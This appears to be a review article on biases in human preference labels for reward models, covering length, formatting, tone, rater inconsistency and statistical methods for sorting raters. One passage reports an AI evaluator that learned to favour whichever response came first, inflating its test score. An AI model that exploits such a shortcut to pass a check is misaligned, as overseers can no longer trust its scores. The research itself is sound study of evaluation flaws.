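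Researchers who choose in advance which features to test may miss the ones that matter. Movva and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference related to raters' choices, holding length fixed. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on responses from different models, responses with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher than those without.

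The effect of tone varied between datasets. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, even though Oprea and Bâra found almost no link between raters' preferences and sentiment or politeness. Among Reddit users, an unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 points and slang raised it by 7. In PRISM, where many conversations are about values and controversial subjects, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points and a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9. A developer therefore can't assume that raters always reward confidence, or that the same correction will work for every dataset.

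These estimates leave out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate the choice there and the method is unlikely to detect it. Both research groups also warn that the effects they report are correlations. On LMArena, for instance, models that use more formatting may also write better answers. But both groups add that a model can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause raters' preferences, so a strong correlation matters even when its cause is unclear.

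### Changing the cue and keeping the content

An experiment that changes only the cue gives the strongest evidence. If two responses differ only in formatting, the quality of their content can't explain why raters prefer one.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), half of the 106 participants read responses and half listened to them. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the effect was stronger for text (a coefficient of 4.92, against 3.52 for audio). This could be because readers can see length at a glance, or because long answers are tiring to listen to. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect in either group is due to longer responses having better content.

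Formatting is easier to isolate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a test of 30 pairs, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. One person preferred Markdown in 63% of pairs and another in 50%. A third chose the first response all 30 times and was excluded. The remaining two chose Markdown 57% of the time overall, 14 points more than prose. That is close to the 19 points on LMArena, but with so few judgments it is also compatible with no preference. Four of the five AI judges, all older models, chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, so they would have been poor substitutes for the human raters in judging formatting.

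Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) lengthened responses by copying and pasting text, which adds words but no information. The longer versions won more often with a small AI judge than with a larger one. Human raters would probably notice the repetition and see it as a fault, which could hide any preference for longer responses.

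Soumik combined two kinds of pairs instead. In the first, a language model expanded an answer of about 64 words to about 178. In the second, Soumik cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was more complete. A judge who likes length should choose the longer version in both kinds, while one who values completeness should choose it reliably only in the second. Soumik gave these pairs only to AI judges, but the pairs would work equally well with people if someone first checked that the expansions added nothing useful.

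### Confident and complex wording

The best-known experiment on tone is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models of that time, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. First, one group of crowdworkers looked for ten types of error and another rated overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they matter more to many users.

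The researchers then added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling a model to write assertively, as if it knew the subject very well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. With other instructions, they asked for technical language or words a child would understand. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses, checked them for errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were.

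Some of these instructions also changed what the models said. Models refused to answer 24% of the time when told to be cautious, up from 3.5%. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers therefore excluded refusals and checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error. The gap between their error count and the crowdworkers' count is an estimate of how many errors the crowdworkers missed.

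Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. They reported a higher error rate for cautious responses than for ordinary ones, although the researchers' count was lower. They also reported similar error rates for simple and complex responses, while the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

This comparison is more informative than the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Its main weakness is that the researchers served as their own experts and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The later work on preference datasets shows that the reward for sounding certain depends on the setting, but it doesn't test whether a confident tone still hides factual errors, and Movva and colleagues removed the questions where that would matter most.

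The experiment also exposed a problem with regressions that use raters' own scores to measure quality. In some pairs, the researchers included a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these responses as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor overall impression had apparently lowered their accuracy scores. If length or tone changes accuracy scores in the same way, a regression that holds those scores fixed will underestimate their effect on the verdict.

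### Lawyers and reversed lengths

Crowdworkers might rely on length because they lack the expertise to judge content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave experienced lawyers work from their own profession. The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included analysing a court order, revising an indemnification clause and drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase.

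For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by asking for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. This gave them an intended ranking that didn't depend on either of the methods they wanted to compare. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad response.

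The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On some tasks, they compared the three responses in pairs. On others, they scored each response against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. They made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

In pairwise comparisons, lawyers preferred the response from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7. When the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task, the comparisons almost always produced the intended ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. The average for rubric scores was only 0.150.

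The rubrics did poorly partly because most of their criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria that award points were ties. A different rubric might have done better. Rubrics also let a developer see where a response gained or lost points, an advantage this test doesn't measure.

Length could also explain the success of the pairwise comparisons, because the response from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A lawyer who always picked the longer response would have scored far better than the actual lawyers did. Pooling the judgments doesn't rule this out, because it would also turn a modest shared preference for length into an almost perfect ranking.

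How often lawyers chose the higher level varied little with the size of the length difference. They chose it in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, with slightly higher rates in the two middle quarters. This could mean that length hardly mattered, or that lawyers noticed which response was longer but not by how much.

To find out, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent response and generated a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent response by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent response had 1,500 words and the good one 1,000, they aimed for a new good response of 2,000 words. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each matched to one they had made before.

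| Comparison | Number | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

Yang and colleagues then used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If *L* is the part associated with length and *Q* is the rest, then:

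$$50\% + Q + L = 70.3\%, \qquad 50\% + Q - L = 43.7\%$$

This gives an *L* of 13.3 points and a *Q* of 7.0. About 66% of the excellent response's original 20.3-point advantage over chance was therefore associated with length, with a wide 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

The researchers warn that this need not be bias. The longer version of a weaker response may contain more useful analysis, and a lawyer could prefer it for that reason. Writing to a word count may also have changed the responses' quality in other ways. Because the experiment changed some of the content along with the length, it is weaker evidence than a test that keeps the content identical. It does show that the intended quality levels influenced the lawyers' choices much less than the original 66.9% suggested.

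The length effect also weakens the case for pairwise comparisons over rubrics. According to the model, lawyers would have chosen the excellent response 57.0% of the time if the lengths had been equal, which isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. However, the two figures come from different sets of judgments. Length may also affect rubric scores, because a longer response has more room to satisfy the criteria, but the follow-up didn't test this. The researchers note that comparisons may be quicker partly because lawyers rely on shortcuts such as length.

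### When raters use the same cue differently

These effects are averages over raters, and an average can hide opposite preferences. Suppose half the raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The longer response then wins half the comparisons, and length appears not to matter, although it strongly affects every rater's choices.

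A regression can detect such a split if it gives each rater a separate length effect, known as a random slope. For rater *i*:

$$\log\frac{P_i(A\text{ chosen})}{P_i(B\text{ chosen})} = (\beta + u_i)\,\Delta\text{length} + \gamma\,\Delta\text{quality}$$

β is still the average effect, and $u_i$ is how far rater $i$ departs from it. In the made-up example, β is zero but the $u_i$ vary widely. Hou and colleagues allowed the effect of length in SciArena to vary by subject, question type and pair of models, but not by rater, so their near-zero average doesn't rule out a split among raters.

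*Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) suggests that separate slopes may not be needed, though it studied a different task, in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators differed substantially, but giving each one a separate baseline captured the differences as well as giving each one separate slopes. The paper concludes that annotators probably differed in how they used the answer scale, not in how they understood the sentences.

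That result doesn't apply to preference labels. When raters choose between two responses in random order, a separate baseline for each rater can only capture a habit of choosing the left or right side. Differences in how raters judge length have to appear in the slopes.

Some evidence suggests that raters differ in this way. Movva and colleagues gave each rater in the Community Alignment dataset separate weights for subjective features of the responses. This improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen, even with a few examples per rater. But a rater who consistently prefers paragraphs to bullet points may simply like paragraphs, so different weights don't show that anyone is using these features as a shortcut for judging quality.

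The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also seem to have differed with experience. In the original comparisons, those with 4 to 7 years' experience chose the higher level, which was nearly always the longer response, about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the researchers' idea of quality, but there were only seven of them. Spending more time didn't reduce the preference for the longer response, as lawyers chose the higher level in 70.8% of slower evaluations and 64.9% of faster ones.

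The wide intervals in the follow-up also suggest that reversing the lengths changed some lawyers' choices much more than others'. If all 300 comparisons had been independent, the interval around the overall drop of 26.7 points would have extended at most about 10 points in each direction. Yang and colleagues' interval, which accounts for the comparisons coming from only 12 lawyers, extends about 15. With so few lawyers, though, the interval itself is uncertain.

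None of these studies estimates the effect of length for each rater while keeping the content the same. Doing so would take many judgments from each person. The follow-up averaged 25 comparisons per lawyer, which gives each lawyer's rate a margin of error of about 20 points. Soumik's two raters, who chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time, could easily have had the same underlying preference.

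## Sorting raters by how they judge

If each label includes the rater's identity, the developer can learn more about each rater by mixing test pairs into the ordinary work. Some check whether a rater judges the same pair the same way twice, and others have a known right answer.

### Repeated, swapped and reworded items

The simplest test is to show a rater some pairs twice and count how often the choice stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others between repeats so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. If five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000 and gives 100 repeats per rater. The paper's minimum is 15 to 20 repeats, which is enough to catch only extreme cases. A rater who makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from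 about 58% to 92%.

Raters can change their choice without making a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who has a 73% chance of choosing A will make the same choice twice only 61% of the time. Close pairs should therefore produce many changed answers even from careful raters, and comparing raters fairly requires repeats of similar difficulty. Raters also learn as they work, so the second answer may be the better one when the repeat comes after a long annotation job, as it did in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeats also lengthen the job, which can make raters more careless.

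A repeated comparison can also swap the positions of the two responses. A rater who always clicks on the left looks consistent when the positions stay the same, but picks the other response when they are swapped. A rater who guesses at random picks the same response about half the time in either case. Picking the same response much less than half the time after a swap therefore suggests that a rater is choosing by position.

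On average, such habits seem to be weak. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the order reversed, and their raters kept the same verdict more than 90% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions, perhaps because the response people read second made a stronger impression. But individual raters can differ sharply from the average, like the person in Soumik's test who chose the first response all 30 times. Asking raters about their habits may not reveal them. Wu recalls an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

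If raters also record how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Let $s_1$ be the preference for whichever response comes first when A is first, and $s_2$ the same when B is first:

$$\text{content} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}$$

A rater who gives the first response +3 when it is A and +1 when it is B has a content preference of 1 for A and an order preference of 2 for whichever response comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applies this split to an AI evaluator that had scored 95.2% on a test in which the better response always came first. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. The evaluator had largely learned to prefer the first response, which raised its score on that test.

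Finally, a developer can change the wording but keep the meaning. For preference labels, rewording the question is safer than rewording the responses, because raters may reasonably care how a response is written. Ghafouri and colleagues consider "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" equivalent, but not "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the second question adds completeness as a criterion. Giving each version to different raters takes little extra work, but differences between the raters can then look like effects of the wording. Giving both versions to the same rater, some days apart, avoids this.

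### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for natural repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' responses out of 100 during conversations. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to score the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately chosen as borderline, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Both datasets contain scores, so someone who changed a score wouldn't necessarily have changed a choice between two responses.

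The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. In an appendix that uses a wider pool of PRISM pairs, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

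These rates overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. PRISM often contains several models' answers to one prompt, and a rater who scores the response "Jacob Zuma" far below GPT-4's answer isn't inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Going by the definitions in the appendix, in about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected.

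The other three pairs are better evidence, because each is the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 24.2% of raters on the reactor prompts and 22.2% on two questions about reverse-engineering an app, but for only 5.0% on two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

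The result still depends on one researcher's judgment that the wordings were equivalent. Raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference. The two app questions had almost the same average score, so those gaps are more likely to come from individual raters being inconsistent.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 exact repeats, in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted these cases into four categories, two of which, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, come from older research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people answered the same political questions almost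 at random from one survey to the next. A constructed preference is one a person works out on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Scores by one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
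| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores disagreed. Without the number of exact repeats on which people did agree, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on how the researchers read each case, including whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that follows largely from the method. The three scores for "Hello" could account for three of the 44 cases. Since people gave their scores during conversations, they may have given the greeting a lower score when another model's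 reply was better.

The distinction between weak preferences and random scores is useful. Someone who values both balance and directness might choose the more balanced response over the more direct one three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. A random score for a greeting, however, contains no information about what the rater values.

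Wu also sees the unnoticed swaps in the choice-blindness experiment as evidence that raters construct preferences, and cites earlier work in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. But Wu's participants recorded their choices before the swap, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original label was a constructed preference.

### Harm ratings and flipped verdicts

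In the paper, raters with below-median inconsistency gave PluriHarms prompts harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other raters did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters also flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper. Inconsistency would then be structured noise, because it would push the pooled ratings towards permissiveness.

However, inconsistency has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

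$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Such a rater might have no stable views, or might judge each request on its details, because Li and colleagues generated prompts on the same subject that ranged from benign to dangerous. Someone who gives nearly everything about child harm a 95 would tend to have a low ratio on that theme and a high average. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between raters who react to the topic and those who consider the particular request.

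The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, but filtering out the less consistent raters accounts for only 17 flips, or 11.3% of prompts.

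Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from the age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures of 97 PluriHarms raters. None of these traits had a clear effect, although the sample was too small to rule out small ones. About half of the remaining variation depended on the harm theme, and only about a tenth on lasting differences between raters. In Li and colleagues' own analysis, traits did predict the harm scores themselves, but explained only about 2% of their variance. A background questionnaire is therefore unlikely to identify consistent raters, and a developer will have to test raters on the task.

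Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, that raters weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. The variation with content is weak evidence against inattention, since people may well skim a greeting or a technical request. The attention checks are stronger evidence, because an inattentive rater should fail some easy items too, although passing a few checks doesn't show that someone read every item carefully.

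### Control pairs and three invented groups

In a control pair, one response is known to be better. These pairs can expose inattention, since even a rater with no opinion about greetings can recognise an obvious error. They can also expose a rater's use of a shortcut if the developer designs the pair so that the shortcut leads to the worse response.

*OffsetBias* (2024) describes how to build such pairs for testing AI judges. The researchers edited 80 examples until they all agreed which response was correct and that the incorrect one had the bias they wanted to test. Length began to sway one judge model when the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one, so the researchers kept the lengths closer together in pairs meant to test other biases. The same procedure applies to people, though the length limit may be different for them.

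To identify raters who judge by length, a developer needs two kinds of control pair, one in which the better response is longer and one in which it is shorter. The pasta question could supply both if the wrong boiling point of 85 °C appeared in the long response of one pair and the short response of the other. The errors should be about equally hard to spot in both kinds of pair.

This example uses three invented groups of raters. Checkers make up 30% of the raters and choose correctly 95% of the time. Recall raters make up 40% and choose correctly 65% of the time. The remaining 30% are length raters, who choose the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of which is better. Each rater judges 20 control pairs of each kind.

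| Group | Expected right when the better response is longer | Expected right when it is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Recall raters | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Length raters | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 50% |

The two-way split shows that the length raters follow a rule, although their overall accuracy is 50%. A rater tossing a coin would get about 10 right of each kind, whereas a length rater's two counts differ by 16 on average. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap, since a recall rater's two counts would differ by more than 6 only about 3% of the time. A developer who saw only the 50% might expect the length raters' errors to be random and to average out.

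An unbalanced set of control pairs can be even more misleading. If the better response were the longer one in all 40 pairs, length raters would be right 36 times, almost as often as checkers (38) and far more often than recall raters (26). The test of the AI evaluator had the same flaw, but with position instead of length. This flaw is easy to introduce when writing control pairs, because the natural way to make a response worse is to leave something out.

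### Inferring the groups from the answers

Real raters don't come with labels such as "checker". A latent-class model infers hidden groups from patterns of answers. It assumes that every rater belongs to one group, and that each group has its own chance of being right on each kind of pair. Suppose a rater gets $a$ of 20 pairs right when the better response is longer and $b$ of 20 when it is shorter. The probability that this rater belongs to group $k$ is proportional to:

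$$\pi_k \; p_k^{\,a}(1-p_k)^{20-a} \; q_k^{\,b}(1-q_k)^{20-b}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the group's share of all raters, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the group's chances of being right on the two kinds of pair. The developer calculates this product for each group and divides it by the sum of the products for all groups.

In the invented example, a rater who scores 18 and 2, the typical score for a length rater, is almost certainly a length rater. Sorting is less reliable with fewer pairs. A rater who scores 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 has a 60% chance of being a length rater and a 39% chance of being a recall rater. If the same rater scored 20 of 20 and 8 of 20, which are the same proportions, the chance of being a length rater would rise to 93%.

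The developer usually has to estimate the shares and success rates as well. A standard procedure starts with a guess at both and uses the formula to calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each group. It then recalculates each group's share and success rates, counting each rater toward each group in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. To choose the number of groups, the developer can fit the model with two, three and four groups and see which version best predicts answers to control pairs left out of the fitting.

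The developer has to interpret the groups the model finds. A group that gets 19 of each kind right might consist of checkers, experts working from memory or people who copy a good chatbot's verdict. Search logs and other reading traces can help tell them apart. The groups may also be less distinct than they are in the model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' average inconsistency ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. If reliance on length also varies continuously, a random-slope regression, which estimates a separate length effect for each rater, describes the raters better than three groups do.

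Raters can be sorted without control pairs. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models for differences between raters, traces models of rater effects back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the right answers and each rater's error rates together from the labels alone. This works well when raters make independent mistakes. If many of them favour length, however, the model can treat longer responses as correct and rate the checkers as less reliable. Even a small set of known answers helps prevent this.

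### Raters who switch strategies

The earlier research on strategy choice suggests that many people don't have one fixed method. Suppose a rater checks half of the pairs and goes by length on the rest. This rater is right, on average, 92.5% of the time when the better response is longer and 52.5% of the time when it is shorter, which could easily produce counts of 18 and 11. A model that must put every rater into one of the three groups would then assign a probability of more than 99.9% to this being a recall rater, although the rater never relies on recall.

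A better model assigns a strategy to each judgment instead of each rater, and gives each rater weights for how often they use each strategy. In this example, checking and recall each have the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, so any gap between the rater's two success rates must come from judging by length. Judging every pair by length would give a gap of 80 points (90% against 10%). The mixed rater's gap is 40 points, so they judge by length half of the time. With 20 pairs of each kind, though, this estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points.

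The weights can also depend on the task. *MiCRo* (2025) treats each preference label as coming from one of several hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the mixture depend on the prompt. For the rater in the example, the weights might show that they check answers to short factual questions but rely on length when judging long essays. To detect this, the developer has to spread the control pairs across subjects and levels of difficulty. Spreading them across a session as well would reveal whether a rater starts by checking and later stops. Response times also hint at how carefully someone judged a particular pair.

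Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose stress as another reason the same person might judge differently at different times. In their simplest model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of choosing response A by $\delta$. The pooled probability then changes by $f\delta$. If a fifth of the labels came from stressed raters and stress raised the probability by 15 percentage points, the pooled probability would rise by 3 points. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

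The paper predicts that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer responses that validate the user's feelings unconditionally. Only a company with records of individual raters could test this, by checking whether their choices change during a session and after periods with many sensitive prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if the choices stayed stable, or if any drift disappeared after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

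The paper contains no rater data, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and similar work. Its planned public audit would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and test whether emotional validation is concentrated in replies to distressed users. Because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's training, the audit couldn't show that stressed raters had influenced a model, though it could show whether the measurements work.

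### Consistent use of the wrong rule

Repeated items can make a bad strategy look reliable. If each judgment in the invented example is independent, checkers make the same choice twice on 90.5% of repeated pairs, length raters on 82% and recall raters on 54.5%. A developer who removed the least consistent raters would lose the recall raters, who are right 65% of the time, and keep the length raters, who are right half the time. Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't expose the length raters, because they can still pick the longer one.

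*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines each rater's agreement with themselves and with other raters into one reliability score. Including agreement with others lowers the score of a single rater who follows an unusual rule, but it protects less against that rule when 30% of the raters use it.

Control pairs detect raters who go by length only because the developer thought of length when writing them. If tone were unrelated to both quality and length, a rater who always picks the more confident response would get about 10 of each kind right and look like someone guessing. To discover this rule, the developer would have to sort the same pairs by tone or write new ones. Control pairs also need an answer that knowledgeable people agree on, so they reveal little about how a rater judges poems or personal advice. Someone who checks facts carefully might still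 judge those by length.

Consistent raters may also interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent in their own choices and pass every factual control pair, yet the two could disagree about a reply to someone who has just lost a job. Consistency tests can't detect this difference, but researchers can find it by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria or by statistically comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

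## Working out what a reward model learns from mixed labels

A developer who has estimated how many raters use each strategy, and how often each strategy gives the right verdict, can use simple arithmetic to work out what a reward model would learn from the pooled labels. The result is exact only for simplified pairs.

### From several groups to one score

If a share $\pi_k$ of the labels comes from group $k$, the pooled probability of choosing A over B is a weighted sum of the groups' own probabilities:

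$$P(A\text{ over }B) = \sum_k \pi_k \, P_k(A\text{ over }B)$$

The groups can be different people, states of one rater (as in the stress model of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk), or strategies that one rater switches between.

A standard reward model has to reproduce all these pooled probabilities with one score per response. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this is generally impossible, even when each group on its own fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

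Pooling averages the raters' choice probabilities rather than their scores. Suppose half of the raters have a score gap of 5 between two responses and the other half have a gap of 1. The two groups choose the better response 99% and 73% of the time, which averages to 86%. A reward model needs a gap of only 1.8 to predict 86%, although the average of the two gaps is 3. Pooling shrinks strong preferences the most, because no group can choose a response more than 100% of the time. As a result, the pooled gaps no longer add up as they must for any set of scores, where the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

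### Fitting the three groups by hand

The three invented groups from the control-pair example show how this works: checkers (30% of raters, right 95% of the time), recall raters (40%, right 65% of the time) and length raters (30%, who choose the longer answer 90% of the time). Suppose that every training pair sets a right answer against a wrong one, and that the two differ in length by exactly one unit, say 100 words. The right answer then wins this often:

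$$\text{when longer: } 0.3(0.95) + 0.4(0.65) + 0.3(0.90) = 81.5\%$$
$$\text{when shorter: } 0.3(0.95) + 0.4(0.65) + 0.3(0.10) = 57.5\%$$

Now give the reward model two weights, $c$ for being correct and $l$ for each unit of length. When the right answer is longer, the score gap is $c + l$, and when it is shorter, the gap is $c - l$. Training matches these gaps to the log odds of the votes:

$$c + l = \ln\frac{0.815}{0.185} = 1.48, \qquad c - l = \ln\frac{0.575}{0.425} = 0.30$$

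Half the sum of the two equations gives $c = 0.89$, and half the difference gives $l = 0.59$. One unit of length is therefore worth about two-thirds as much as being right, even though 70% of the raters ignore length.

If raters who choose at random replace the length raters, the right answer wins 69.5% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of mixture to model raters who judge carefully with some probability and otherwise choose at random.

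| Remaining 30% of raters | Right answer wins when longer | Right answer wins when shorter | Average | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length raters | 81.5% | 57.5% | 69.5% | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Coin tossers | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0 |

The average accuracy of the labels is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to predict which reward model training will produce. Testing the finished reward model could also fail to reveal the difference. On a test made of the same kind of pairs used in training, both versions would score the right answer higher every time and get 100%.

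The difference appears with larger gaps in length. If the reward is linear in length, a wrong answer that is two units longer than the right one gets 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 points for its extra length, while the right answer gets 0.89 points for being correct. The wrong answer scores 0.29 points higher. Any wrong answer more than about one and a half units longer than the right one would outscore it.

The raters might not make this mistake. If length raters care only about which answer is longer, and not by how much, the right answer would still win 57.5% of the votes against a wrong answer two units longer. The reward model predicts 43%, because a single score per answer can't represent a preference for the longer answer that ignores the size of the difference. If the training data has one-unit pairs at every length, each extra unit has to add 0.59 to the score, so two units have to add 1.18. A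 real reward model is a neural network, which can learn a nonlinear relation between length and score, and training on pairs with larger length differences would push it to do so. The 0.29 therefore illustrates a risk and does not predict how a real model would score these answers.

One score per answer can't reproduce all of this pool's choices. Take four answers: a long right one, a short right one, a long wrong one and a short wrong one. Suppose checkers and recall raters toss a coin between two answers that are both right or both wrong, and length raters toss a coin between two of the same length. The long right answer then beats the short right one 62% of the time (log odds of 0.49), and the short right answer beats the short wrong one 69.5% of the time (0.82). To fit both results, the long right answer must score 1.31 (0.49 + 0.82) above the short wrong one, but when raters compare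 those two directly, the log odds are 1.48.

That misfit is small. If all six possible pairs are equally common, the best compromise comes within two percentage points of every choice rate. In this example, the weight on length does far more harm than the misfit.

### What the fitted scores rank by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking the scores converge to for pools of any kind. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, the instructions or a lapse of judgment. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others. This is the Borda count, a long-studied voting rule.

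Under this rule, raters who choose at random don't change the order of the responses, because they pull every response's win rate towards one half by the same proportion. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the fitted order matches the order of the responses' average value to raters if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Raters who judge by length violate the same-distribution condition because their errors favor some responses over others.

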